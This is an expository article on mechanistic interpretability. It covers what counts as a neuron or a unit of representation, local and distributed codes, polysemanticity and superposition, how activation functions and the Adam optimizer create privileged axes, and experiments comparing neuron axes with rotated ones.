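# Neurons and units of representation in neural networks

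## What a neuron is and what counts as a unit of representation

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. For example, it might turn the pixels of a photograph into a score for each of a thousand labels, or the words of a sentence into a probability for every possible next word. Between the input and output are thousands or millions of small components of the same kind, called "neurons" after the nerve cells that loosely inspired them. Engineers don't set the numbers inside these neurons by hand; a training procedure gradually adjusts them until the outputs are good. Engineers can therefore know exactly what arithmetic a neuron performs without knowing what it is for.

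Neurons are part of a network's architecture, so a researcher can count them from its specification. A unit of representation is whatever in the network stands for one thing, such as the colour red or the fact that a passage is in Korean, and finding one takes experiments. It may be a single neuron, part of one, or a pattern across many. If the units are single neurons, a researcher can explain the network by going through its neurons one at a time; otherwise, the researcher must first work out what the units are.

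### The neuron as a component

A neuron takes in a list of numbers x, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more number b (the bias) and passes the total through an activation function f:

a = f(w · x + b)

The dot product w · x is the weighted sum, and the output a is the neuron's activation. ReLU, a common activation function, returns the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives a small example with no bias. The inputs are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and the weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so the sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666, which ReLU leaves unchanged. For the same inputs, a neighbouring neuron with weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92 has a sum of about −3.02, so it outputs zero.

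Neurons that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer, and their activations serve as inputs to the next layer. A layer of n neurons outputs n numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in an n-dimensional space called the layer's activation space. Each neuron is one axis of that space, and a direction in it is a weighted combination of neurons. In a layer of two neurons, for example, the direction (1, 1) weights both equally. In convolutional image networks, "neuron" usually means a filter that slides over the whole image and produces a map of activations, although Feucht and Bau note that some researchers call the filter's output a channel and use "neuron" for a single position in the map.

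Current language models use an architecture called the transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running list of numbers for each token, the residual stream. Every layer reads from this stream and adds its output back to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, set out the two steps of a transformer block. Leaving aside a rescaling operation, they amount to

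h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′), where MLP(h′) = W₂ f(W₁h′ + b₁) + b₂

Attention moves information between tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, which contains the neurons, then processes each token separately. Each neuron's input weight vector, or read direction, is a row of the matrix W₁, and its output weight vector, or write direction, is a column of W₂. The layer adds each neuron's write direction to the stream in proportion to that neuron's activation. An MLP layer usually has several times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Because every step only adds to the stream, the stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything earlier layers have added.

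The residual stream also has axes, one for each number in the list, but researchers do not normally call them neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why, using the example of a word embedding, the vector that a network assigns to a word. Multiplying the embedding by an invertible matrix M, and the weights that read it by M⁻¹, changes the meaning of every axis but not what the network computes, so no axis of the embedding space can be special. In an MLP layer, the same kind of change generally does alter what the network computes, because f acts on each neuron's sum separately. The neurons of an MLP layer therefore form a privileged basis, a set of axes that the network's operations treat differently from other directions, and the paper reserves the word "neuron" for axes of this kind. A privileged basis makes training somewhat more likely to align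 what the network represents with single neurons, but does not guarantee it.

### When a component stands for something

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal item that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to neural networks. The vehicle may be a neuron or a direction, and the content may be a curve, the Golden Gate Bridge or positive sentiment. On this account, a representation must carry information about something and help produce behaviour that suits what it represents. Most researchers require both conditions in some form, though they do not always test for both.

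A unit can carry information about something without representing it. The pixels of a photograph carry all the information there is about whether it shows a cat, but nobody would say that a pixel represents cats. Information can also be complete but out of reach of the next neuron. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) considered a tiny language in which *wig* and *leg* are words but *weg* and *lig* are not. If one unit stands for each letter in each position, every string produces its own pattern, so the pattern determines whether the string is a word. But no single further unit that adds up weighted inputs and fires above a threshold T can pick out the words. To fire for both words, it needs w + i and l + e each to exceed T, where the letters stand for the connection weights (the shared g only shifts the threshold), so the four weights must total more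 than 2T. To stay silent for the other two strings, it needs w + e and l + i each to be no more than T, so the same four weights must total at most 2T, and no set of weights can meet both conditions.

Showing that a network uses the information a unit carries therefore requires separate evidence. Researchers usually get it by switching a component off (ablation) or forcing it on, and observing what changes downstream. Feucht and Bau describe an experiment on a scene-classification network in which one unit responded to snow. Setting that unit to zero cut accuracy on the class "ski resort" by 9 to 10 percent. The unit's response shows that it carries information about snow, and the drop in accuracy shows that later layers rely on that information.

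Even together, the two conditions don't settle exactly what a state represents. Williams and colleagues ask what makes an internal state represent cats rather than cat-shaped things, and philosophers disagree over whether the answer lies in the state's causes, its effects, its training history or its relations to other states. This is a practical problem because a detector of fur texture and a detector of dogs will fire on many of the same photographs, and switching off either will harm the recognition of dogs. Telling them apart requires inputs that contain only one of the two, such as a hairless dog or a fur coat. Interventions have a further limit, which Barez and colleagues illustrate with refusal in language models. Finding a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing a request shows that the direction affects refusal, but not that the model represents refusal there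 and nowhere else.

### Competing definitions of a feature

Researchers usually call what a network represents a "feature", but the word's meaning varies. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds that researchers use it for individual neurons, directions in activation space and nodes in a circuit (a subnetwork that carries out some task), and traces the ambiguity to a real disagreement about the right level of analysis. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses the word more narrowly, for a unit in the hidden layer of a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network that researchers train to decompose the first network's activations.

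The loosest definition makes a feature any function of the input. This is exact but too broad. Olah objects in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* that it counts a detector of "cars and cats" as a feature just as much as a detector of cars, although the former looks like an arbitrary mixture. Requiring that people be able to understand the property removes such mixtures, but it makes the definition depend on human vocabulary. Elhage and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. If it had found a chemical structure unknown to biologists, that structure would surely be a feature, but this definition would exclude it.

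Elhage and colleagues tentatively preferred to define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admitted that this definition is slightly circular. It is also unclear how large is "sufficiently large". Drawing on work on neurons in language models, Feucht and Bau raise the possibility that a small model might have one neuron for text in capitals where a larger one has separate neurons for acronyms, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. If neurons keep dividing in this way as networks grow, the definition would never produce a final list of features. Olah leans towards defining features as the independent units into which a representation can be decomposed. This definition avoids referring to humans or imaginary networks, but "independent" still has to be explained.

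The most recent definition, from Barez and colleagues, includes both conditions. They define a feature associated with a concept as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts the concept's presence and causally influences it. A geometric structure can be a direction or a curved surface, so the definition does not assume a particular shape. They are less clear about whether features must be interpretable by humans. They allow for concepts that have no human description, but elsewhere tie the word "feature" to concepts that humans can interpret.

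Much of the confusion comes from not distinguishing vehicle from content, and having a separate term for each is enough to prevent it. We can use "feature" for the content, which is a property of the input or the coming output that a network represents. A "unit of representation" is then the vehicle, which is the part or pattern that stands for that one property and that the rest of the network uses as standing for it. Some papers already make a similar distinction in their notation. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) defines a feature as a pattern in the input that a layer encodes, a feature vector as the direction of the encoding, and a feature activation as how strongly the pattern is present in a given input.

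Better vocabulary will not settle whether a network has one correct set of units, though researchers have often written as if it must have one. Learned decompositions have not been unique so far, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) stresses, and one broad feature may split into several narrow ones depending on the settings a researcher chooses. Williams and colleagues are not troubled by this. They argue that biologists study cells and organs without asking which is the true level, and that a decomposition that helps to control outputs need not be the one that helps to explain generalisation. That seems right about levels of detail, but it does not make all decompositions equal, because the weights of the later layers are fixed and may respond to "car" and "cat" separately but not to an arbitrary blend of the two.

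### Local and distributed codes

The idea that single neurons represent things came from the study of animals. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues reported that the frog's retina has five classes of output cell, each responding to a different pattern in space and time. In *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, Barlow (1969) described such cells as performing "feature extraction", a phrase engineers used at the time, and recalled that he had at first believed little of the claim. He later developed the idea in *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), which proposed five "dogmas" about how the firing of single cells relates to perception. One is that interactions between cells are the right level at which to understand nervous function. Another is that the sensory system represents the stimulus as completely as it can with as few active neurons as possible.

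In 1986, Hinton and colleagues defended a different scheme, distributed representation, in which each entity corresponds to a pattern of activity over many computing elements and each element helps represent many entities. They called a representation local if it uses one element for each entity. Their chapter appeared in the two volumes on parallel distributed processing by Rumelhart and McClelland (1986) and their research group. Paul Smolensky, who also contributed to the volumes, held that concepts in such networks are patterns over many units, and that a single unit's meaning is much finer-grained than the concepts people consciously use. He called this level of description subsymbolic.

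One argument for distributed codes was that they are efficient. Suppose that n units must record the position of a dot in a plane, and that each unit switches on when the dot lies inside its own circular zone of radius r. As the dot moves along a straight line, the pattern of active units changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of a zone, and the line crosses every zone whose centre lies within r of it. The number of distinguishable positions along the line is therefore proportional to n × r, and in a space of k dimensions to n × rᵏ⁻¹. Doubling the radius in six dimensions makes the code 2⁵ = 32 times as accurate, although each unit becomes less specific. A local code, which divides the space into small separate zones with one unit each, has an accuracy that grows only with the kth root of n. Hinton and colleagues acknowledged that the distributed method works only when the things to be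 represented are sparse, because many arrangements of several dots close together produce the same pattern.

The distinction between local and distributed representations is less firm than these definitions suggest. In his *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, Hinton reasons that each neuron must represent something, and must be a local representation of that thing. "Distributed" then describes a many-to-many relation between two kinds of representation, such as concepts and neurons. He compares calling a representation "distributed" to calling an object "moving", which makes sense only relative to something else.

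In 1981, James McClelland and David Rumelhart built a model of reading with one layer of units for the strokes of letters, a second for letters and a third for whole words. Roy (2012), in *A theory of the brain*, observes that everyone regards this as a standard local model. Yet each word activates several letter units and each letter unit is used in many words, which is the definition of a distributed representation. The unit for T is a local representation of a letter and also part of a distributed representation of words. Roy concludes that local and distributed models have the same structure and differ only in whether a unit's activity means something on its own.

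So a neuron can be called local only with respect to a particular thing. Roy's example was an easy case because the designers had labeled the units. A trained network comes without labels, and an observer who is free to choose any label can make almost any neuron local for something, even if only for "whatever switches this neuron on". The condition of use guards against such arbitrary labels, since an interpretation is justified when later layers use the neuron's activation as a sign of that one thing. Olah similarly compares neurons to variables in a computer program, which get their meaning from how the program's operations use them.

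### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image classifier, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) uses feature visualisation to study it, starting from an arbitrary image and altering it step by step to raise the neuron's activation. The resulting pictures showed the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, so the neuron is not detecting a shape they share, such as round eyes that resemble headlights. Language models have such neurons too. One that Anthropic has described in a small model was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

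A neuron of this sort is called polysemantic, and one that responds to a single thing is called monosemantic. Barez and colleagues define a neuron as polysemantic if two distinct concepts each activate it strongly and intervening on those activations affects the behaviour tied to each concept. Such neurons make a network's weights harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that a connection between two neurons with five meanings each amounts to 25 connections, which nobody can consider separately.

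The label "polysemantic" depends on an interpretation, just as "local" does. A neuron that tracked the entropy of a gas would respond both when the gas warmed up and when two gases mixed. It would look polysemantic to an observer who had never studied thermodynamics. Some neurons listed as polysemantic may likewise track a single concept that is unfamiliar to us, though this is hard to believe of a neuron that responds to cats and cars, given the pictures.

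Superposition is a property of a whole representation, whereas "polysemantic" describes how one neuron responds, though people often use the two words interchangeably. A representation in superposition holds more features than it has dimensions, in directions that overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues test for this using a matrix W with one column for each feature's direction. The representation is in superposition if WᵀW, the table of dot products between all pairs of directions, has no inverse, which is always the case when there are more features than dimensions.

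Two neurons are enough to separate the ideas. Let them be linear, so that f changes nothing, and let feature s lie along the direction (1, 1) and feature t along (1, −1). The activations are

a₁ = s + t and a₂ = s − t

Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But there is no superposition, because there are two features in two dimensions and their directions are at right angles. Half the sum of the activations always gives exactly s, and half the difference gives exactly t. WᵀW has 2 in each diagonal position and 0 elsewhere, so it is invertible.

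Now add a third feature u along (1, 0), so that a₁ = s + t + u while a₂ stays the same. An input with only u present, at strength 1, produces the activations (1, 0). So does an input with only s and t present, each at strength one half. The two inputs can't be distinguished from their activations, and WᵀW no longer has an inverse. Representing more features than there are neurons in this way is called superposition. It causes few errors if s and t rarely occur together, because activations of (1, 0) then nearly always mean that only u is present.

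Linear neurons have no privileged basis, so they are not neurons by the stricter usage of Elhage and colleagues, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees would make each of them monosemantic. An example with a nonlinear activation function avoids both problems. Suppose a network must multiply two numbers x and y. A natural method uses the identity xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, with some ReLU neurons approximating the first square and others the second. A researcher who varied x and y one at a time would find neurons that respond to both and might call them polysemantic. The problem has only two dimensions, so the neurons mix x and y as part of the calculation, not for lack of space. One could also treat x + y and x − y as the real features, which would make the neurons monosemantic, so whether they count as polysemantic again depends on the interpretation.

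Superposition can also occur where there are no neurons in the strict sense, such as in a word embedding or the residual stream. In a layer of neurons, superposition makes some neurons polysemantic if every feature activates at least one neuron, because there are more features than neurons and some neuron must respond to more than one. But superposition is only one of several explanations for polysemantic neurons, so finding one is weak evidence of superposition.

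One layer of InceptionV1 has a clean car detector, which combines wheels at the bottom of its receptive field with car windows at the top. In the next layer, the car feature is spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and argued that it saves neurons, since a later layer can still recover the dog feature as long as cars and dogs do not appear together. The network had already separated cars from dogs before it mixed them, so the mixing did not result from an inability to detect them separately. But this observation does not show that the layer has more features than neurons, as the 2022 definition of superposition requires. A car feature that merely lay at an angle to the neuron axes would look much the same.

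The two cases need different remedies. If features only lie at an angle to the neuron axes, and there are no more of them than dimensions, a suitable change of axes gives each feature its own axis. Under superposition, there are more features than dimensions, so no change of axes can do this. Researchers instead have to look for a larger set of overlapping directions, which is the purpose of sparse autoencoders. The cat and car neuron could occur in either case.

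## How the activation function shapes what a neuron can represent

The activation function influences whether training is likely to produce features that lie along a single neuron's axis or at an angle to it. It also limits what a neuron can represent, because it determines whether the neuron can be fully off, whether its output can be negative, and how precisely that output records a feature's strength.

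### What one neuron's output can carry

A neuron's weighted sum plus its bias, z, can be any number. The table shows what four common activation functions make of it.

| z | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| tanh | −0.995 | −0.76 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.995 |
| GELU | −0.004 | −0.16 | 0 | 0.84 | 2.996 |
| Swish | −0.14 | −0.27 | 0 | 0.73 | 2.86 |

A ReLU neuron outputs zero whenever its sum is zero or less, so the next layer receives the same value for a sum of −0.1 as for one of −3. Above zero, the output has no upper limit. The neuron can therefore represent a feature as absent or as present to some degree, which suits features that most inputs lack, such as snow or Korean text. Representing a quantity that can be positive or negative, such as how much brighter or darker a patch is than its surroundings, takes two ReLU neurons with opposite weights, since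 ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z.

Tanh runs from −1 to 1 and equals zero at only one point, so a tanh neuron is almost never exactly off. Because its output can be positive or negative, a single neuron can represent a pair of opposites. Tanh also saturates, so raising z from 0 to 1 moves the output by 0.76, but raising it from 3 to 4 moves it by only 0.004. The output therefore indicates how strong something is when z is near zero, but little more than its sign when z is far from zero. A network can also use −1 as the resting value, because a neuron that outputs −1 on most inputs adds a constant that the next layer's bias can cancel.

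GELU and Swish are smoothed versions of ReLU. GELU(z) = z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Swish(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which some papers call SiLU. Both give small negative outputs when z is negative. GELU reaches its minimum of about −0.17 near z = −0.75, and Swish reaches its minimum of about −0.28 near z = −1.28. Both approach zero as z decreases further. A neuron using either function is therefore only approximately off when z is negative, and these small outputs can add up to a significant amount across a layer, which may have thousands of neurons.

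Many current language models use gated neurons, which take two readings of the input with separate weight vectors, x_gate = w_gate · x and x_in = w_in · x, and multiply them after passing one through an activation function:

a = Swish(x_gate) · x_in

If x_gate is 3 and x_in is 2, the activation is about 5.7. If x_in is −2 instead, it is about −5.7. A gated neuron can therefore be strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others, whereas a plain Swish neuron never goes below about −0.28. When x_gate is negative, the activation has the opposite sign to x_in and is usually small. For example, it is about −0.28 when x_gate is −3 and x_in is 2. It can still be large, because x_in has no limit. One gated neuron may have separate roles for its positive and negative activations, depending partly on how its weight vectors relate to one another. A researcher who looks only at the inputs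 with the highest activations would miss any role played by the negative ones.

None of these functions gives the simplest code, which is 1 when a feature is present and 0 when it is absent. A step function would, as the threshold units did in the *wig* and *leg* example, but it interferes with training. Training calculates how the network's error would change if each weight changed slightly (the gradient), then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. A slight change in the weights doesn't change a step function's output, except at the threshold, where the slope is undefined. The gradient for every weight feeding the neuron is then zero, which gives no information about which way to adjust the weights.

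A steep curve such as σ(kz) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵏᶻ) approaches a step as k grows, but then only sums close to the threshold produce a useful gradient. At z = 1, the slope is about 0.2 when k = 1 and about 0.0005 when k = 10. Two ReLU neurons together can approximate a step somewhat better, because ReLU(kz + ½) − ReLU(kz − ½) is exactly 0 below a ramp of width 1/k and exactly 1 above it, but training then has to keep the two neurons matched. Engineers can also train a real step function by substituting the gradient of a smoother one, though the updates then no longer follow the true slope.

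In practice, activations are usually graded, and weak ones are ambiguous. A ReLU output of 0.2 might reflect a faint instance of the feature, an uncertain one, or interference from something else that overlaps with the neuron's read direction.

*The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models*, a class project, compared activation functions in small networks that compress ten features into five numbers and then rebuild them. Each network computes x′ = f(WᵀWx + b). With ReLU, the networks relied heavily on superposition when each feature was absent from more than 90 percent of inputs. With GELU and Swish, they generally put at most two features on any one of the five numbers, and one of the two dominated. With tanh, there was almost no superposition. The project attributes this to its target values, which lay between 0 and 1 and so made the negative half of tanh useless.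 Because f acts on the rebuilt features, not on the five compressed numbers, the experiment measures how well each function removes interference at the output. It is only weak evidence about what a hidden neuron with the same function would represent.

### Why a rotation matters

The activation function has a further effect that appears only when we consider a whole layer. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, begin with a network that has two layers and no activation function, so that its output is W₂W₁x. Let R be a rotation of the space between the layers. If we rotate the first layer's output and build the reverse rotation into the second layer's weights, we get

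(W₂R⁻¹)(RW₁)x = W₂W₁x

As with the word embedding, changing the axes does not change the output. A single neuron in such a network could respond to anything, so studying neurons one at a time would be pointless.

ReLU breaks this freedom because it acts on each neuron's sum separately. Take a layer of two neurons with sums z = (1, −1), and let R be an anticlockwise turn of 45 degrees. Turning z first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves alone:

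ReLU(Rz) = (1.41, 0)

Applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), and turning that gives

R·ReLU(z) = (0.71, 0.71)

The order of the rotation and ReLU matters, so the rotation changes what the layer computes, and the next layer can't always undo the change. Without the rotation, ReLU turns the sums (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) into (0, 1) and (0, 0), which are still different. The rotation takes the same sums to (−1.41, 0) and (0, −1.41). ReLU then turns both into (0, 0), so no later layer can recover the difference between them.

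The next layer can always undo swapping two ReLU neurons or doubling one neuron's sum, and with tanh it can also undo flipping a neuron's sign. These changes only reorder, stretch or reverse the axes and never mix them, which is why the neurons of a layer form a privileged basis. Functions that make neurons compete, such as SoLU and TopK, also create a privileged basis, because a rotation changes which neuron has the largest sum.

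In a transformer, the privileged basis belongs to the MLP activations, the numbers that come out of the activation function. The MLP layer's output lacks one because W₂ has mixed the activations together. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) point out in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that everything that reads from or writes to the residual stream does so through a matrix, so the stream's axes are by design as arbitrary as those of a word embedding. The activations are therefore the place to look for meaningful neurons. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) note in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* that circuits traced through the activations can be as sparse as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features.

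Whether training actually places features along the neuron axes is a question for experiments.

### Comparing neurons with random directions

In 2013, a common way to interpret a neuron was to collect the images that activated it most and see what they had in common. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) applied the same procedure to random directions in a layer's activation space. If φ(x) is the layer's activation vector for image x, they found the unseen images with the largest φ(x) · v, where v was either a neuron's axis or a random direction. They tested AlexNet, an early image classifier, and a network that read handwritten digits. In the digit network, the top images for one neuron shared a diagonal straight stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. Overall, the random directions looked just as meaningful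 as the neurons. The researchers concluded that the meaning lay in the activation space as a whole, not in individual neurons.

This test was weak because it relied on people's impressions of a few images at the extreme end of each direction. In a well-trained network, similar images tend to have similar activation vectors, so the images furthest along almost any direction will probably have something in common.

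*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) counted the concepts that a layer's units detect, instead of relying on impressions. The researchers assembled images in which people had labelled the regions showing each of more than a thousand concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For each unit of a convolutional network, they marked the places where its activation was in its top 0.5 percent and compared these with the labelled regions for each concept. The unit's score for a concept was the area of their overlap divided by the total area they covered, measured over the whole dataset. A unit with a score above 0.04 counted as a detector of that concept, and a layer's score was the number of different concepts its units detected. As a check, the researchers took the units that human raters had already found interpretable and asked people whether the automatic labels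 described them well. In AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, 71 percent of these labels were judged to be good descriptions.

They then applied a random rotation to the 256 units of that layer in a version of AlexNet trained to classify scenes. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent, and smaller rotations caused smaller falls. The rotated layer contained the same information, since the rest of the network could reverse the rotation and classify every image as before. So the concepts aligned better with the original units than with random directions. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer paper on the method, repeated the test on two other networks, one trained on a different set of scenes and one on objects, and rotation significantly reduced both networks' scores.

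The 80 percent figure fairly clearly settles the disagreement with Szegedy and colleagues for that layer. However, a score of 0.04 is a low threshold, and the method can only find concepts on its list, so it would not count an axis that matched a concept nobody had labelled.

### Do separately trained networks find the same axes?

Another approach, which needs no human labels, is to compare networks that start from different random weights. If certain axes suit a task, these networks might arrive at similar neurons. *Convergent Learning* (2015), an early study, found that some features appeared reliably in several networks. It also found that groups of neurons in different networks covered the same low-dimensional spaces, but the particular axes within those spaces differed.

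Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, developed a more exact comparison. They show two networks the same images and record each neuron's responses as a list xᵢ in one network and yⱼ in the other, scaled so that xᵢ · yⱼ is the correlation between the two neurons. The similarity of the networks is then

s = max over P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ (xᵢ · yⱼ)

where Pᵢⱼ is the share of the matching that pairs neuron i with neuron j. Every neuron in a network has the same total share, so the matching cannot ignore awkward neurons. This matters when the networks differ in width. Suppose that X and Y are uncorrelated networks with three neurons each and that Z contains copies of all six. If each neuron in X and Y simply took its best partner in Z, both would look identical to Z. Soft matching gives each a score of one half.

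The researchers compared image classifiers trained from different random starting weights, with different architectures and on different datasets. In each case, they gradually rotated one network's activations and recalculated s, the measure of how well the networks matched. The match was best with no rotation and declined as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers. The axes of separately trained networks therefore align more than chance would predict.

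Brown and colleagues reported a less encouraging result the same year. They paired the neurons of two separately trained networks as well as possible, measured how closely the pairs matched, and repeated this for wider and wider networks. The match hardly improved, even though the widest networks had 32 times as many channels as the narrowest standard version. For all but the narrowest networks, two untrained networks matched each other better than two trained ones. That comparison is hard to interpret, because untrained neurons may all respond to the same crude properties of an image, such as its contrast, and so match easily. But it doesn't support the idea that training leads every network to the same set of neurons.

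They also tested whether a network could learn to work with arbitrary axes. Starting with an image classifier that was 92 percent accurate, they rotated the first layer's sums before the activation function, froze that layer and retrained everything after it. They then did the same to each later layer in turn. Retraining could not undo the rotations, and accuracy fell substantially, by about as much as if the frozen layers had never been trained. The axes of a trained layer therefore matter, although other sets of axes can work equally well.

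These findings are compatible, since a partial match between neurons would produce both. Khosla and Williams found that two networks match better in their own axes than in rotated ones, while Brown and colleagues found that the networks don't come close to having the same neurons. When Brown and colleagues trained a second network with just its first two blocks copied from another and frozen, the later neurons of the two matched much better. Some of the seemingly arbitrary differences between later layers therefore follow from differences in the first few.

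Some evidence suggests that particular axes help performance. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained 180 image classifiers, rewarding each for either matching or avoiding the axes of a reference network. For every layer they tried, the networks that matched were more accurate, and the difference grew with depth. However, the reward used soft matching, which also reflects the overall arrangement of the activations. A network that avoids the reference may therefore lose accuracy because it has given up a good arrangement, regardless of its axes. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that the constraints of a hard task force networks towards shared axes.

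### Moving the axes of the activation function

All these networks applied their activation functions along the neuron axes, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of the function from anything else that might be special about neurons. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, separates them by applying tanh along other axes. For any set of perpendicular unit vectors bᵢ, one can define

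f(z) = Σᵢ tanh(z · bᵢ) bᵢ

If the bᵢ are the neuron axes, the function is ordinary tanh. If they are rotated, it acts along directions that each combine many neurons.

Bird trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short vector and then rebuild the image from it, on handwritten digits and small photographs, and examined the short vector. In the main experiment, the vector had 24 dimensions and the activation function acted only after it, so the function could not have shaped the vector simply by squashing it. Bird also chose a plain optimizer and random starting weights with no preferred axes. The measurement rotates a direction through the plane containing two axes and counts the activation vectors close to that direction, which in this experiment meant within about 26 degrees.

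Before training, the beam contained few vectors wherever it pointed. After training, the representations had aligned with the activation function's new axes, so the count rose and fell as the beam turned, with peaks along those axes. The peaks contained around 90 percent of the dataset in some planes but almost nothing in many others. Bird found no comparable pattern when repeating the sweep with the standard neuron axes or random ones.

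The activations did not always settle on the axes. Bird also tried functions with n + 1 evenly spread directions in an n-dimensional space. With these functions, the small autoencoders placed their activations as far from those directions as possible, while the larger ones placed them close. An activation function makes certain directions special, but whether features gather along those directions or between them seems to depend on the function and the network.

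Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, goes on to remove the special directions altogether. The comparison is between ordinary tanh and a version that shortens the whole activation vector without changing its direction:

f(z) = tanh(‖z‖) · z/‖z‖

For this function, f(Rz) = R·f(z) for every rotation R, so it privileges no axes. Bird trained five autoencoders with ordinary tanh and five with the symmetric version, otherwise identical, on the same photographs. With ordinary tanh, the activations gathered into narrow beams, mostly along the axes or on the diagonals between them. The number of activations close to the planes between axes rose from about 2,000 to about 200,000 during training. With the symmetric version, it stayed near 2,000 and the activations spread out more smoothly. A pair of functions based on Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative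 sums without removing them, produced a similar difference.

Some deeper networks with the symmetric function also formed clusters, but these did not line up with the axes. Apparently the data alone can produce clusters, and the activation function influences where they lie. Together the two papers give the clearest evidence that the function causes the alignment, because nothing else differed. But their networks were small autoencoders with at most a few dozen neurons in the layer studied, so the papers do not show how strong the effect is in a large language model.

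### Axes without an activation function

Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers, a few axes of the residual stream carry values up to 20 times larger than any other. This is unexpected because the residual stream, unlike a layer of neurons, has no activation function, so it should have no special axes. If features pointed in random directions, a large value would be spread thinly over all the axes.

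Elhage and colleagues looked for the cause of these extreme values in a model with 200 million parameters. A typical layer had them on between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 axes in its residual stream. As a general test, they used kurtosis, which measures how much of a distribution's spread comes from extreme values. The components of a random direction in a high-dimensional space behave like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The kurtosis of the stream's components was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

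One possible cause of the extreme values was the rescaling operation in each block, which treats axes individually to a small extent. Replacing it with a version that ignores the axes did not remove them. Another possible cause was the limited precision of computer arithmetic, but rotating the entire trained model barely affected its performance. The researchers then trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models learned as well as the ordinary one, so a transformer does not need special axes in its stream. The stream's kurtosis fell to about 3. When every layer used the same rotation, the extreme values reappeared in the axes that the layers used for their own weights.

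That pointed to Adam, the optimizer used to train the network. Plain gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, whatever axes describe it. Adam divides the change to each weight by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been. On Adam's first step, a gradient of (1, 0) produces a step proportional to (1, 0). The same gradient turned by 45 degrees is (0.71, 0.71), and it produces a step proportional to (1, 1), which is 1.41 times as long. With Adam, the axes in which the computer stores the weights therefore affect how the network learns.

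Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam after ruling out other causes, but did not claim proof. In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) tested this directly by training the same 12-million-parameter language model on children's stories with Adam and with gradient descent plus momentum. With Adam, the excess kurtosis (the amount above 3) passed 100. With gradient descent and momentum it stayed near 0, although this model took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same performance. This is strong evidence that Adam causes the extreme values in a small model.

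An axis with large values may not represent anything, so De Varda and colleagues tested whether the stream's axes match anything outside the model. Using 12 language models, they found the single axis of a model's stream that correlated best with each unit of a target, then checked the correlation on new inputs. When the target was another language model, the average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is tiny, but the original axes did better in all 12 pairs. They also matched people's brain responses to sentences, and linguistic properties such as grammatical correctness, slightly better than randomly rotated axes did. In every case, a rotation chosen to fit the target did better still, usually by a wide margin. De Varda and colleagues call the axes "partially canonical".

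The advantage of the original axes was close to zero in untrained models and grew during training, which suggests that learning produces most of it. The Adam optimizer is one possible cause, but the researchers did not train models without it, so this remains a conjecture. They also suggest that an axis of the residual stream may respond as a few MLP neurons do if those neurons supply most of its input. They report that the original axes come much closer to the best possible rotation in vision and hearing networks.

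A privileged axis is not necessarily monosemantic, as de Varda and colleagues stress. For example, the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts lies on a privileged axis, because the network applies ReLU to it. The rotation test of Bau and colleagues is consistent with this, because it counted a unit that detected several concepts only for the one it matched best. Even the number of meanings can be unclear. Bird gives an example from an autoencoder trained on photographs, where one hand-picked axis was strongly positive for trucks and cars and strongly negative for dogs and cats. The axis might represent a single scale from machines to pets, or two features that share an axis because they rarely appear in the same picture.

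## What a neuron's weights read, combine and write

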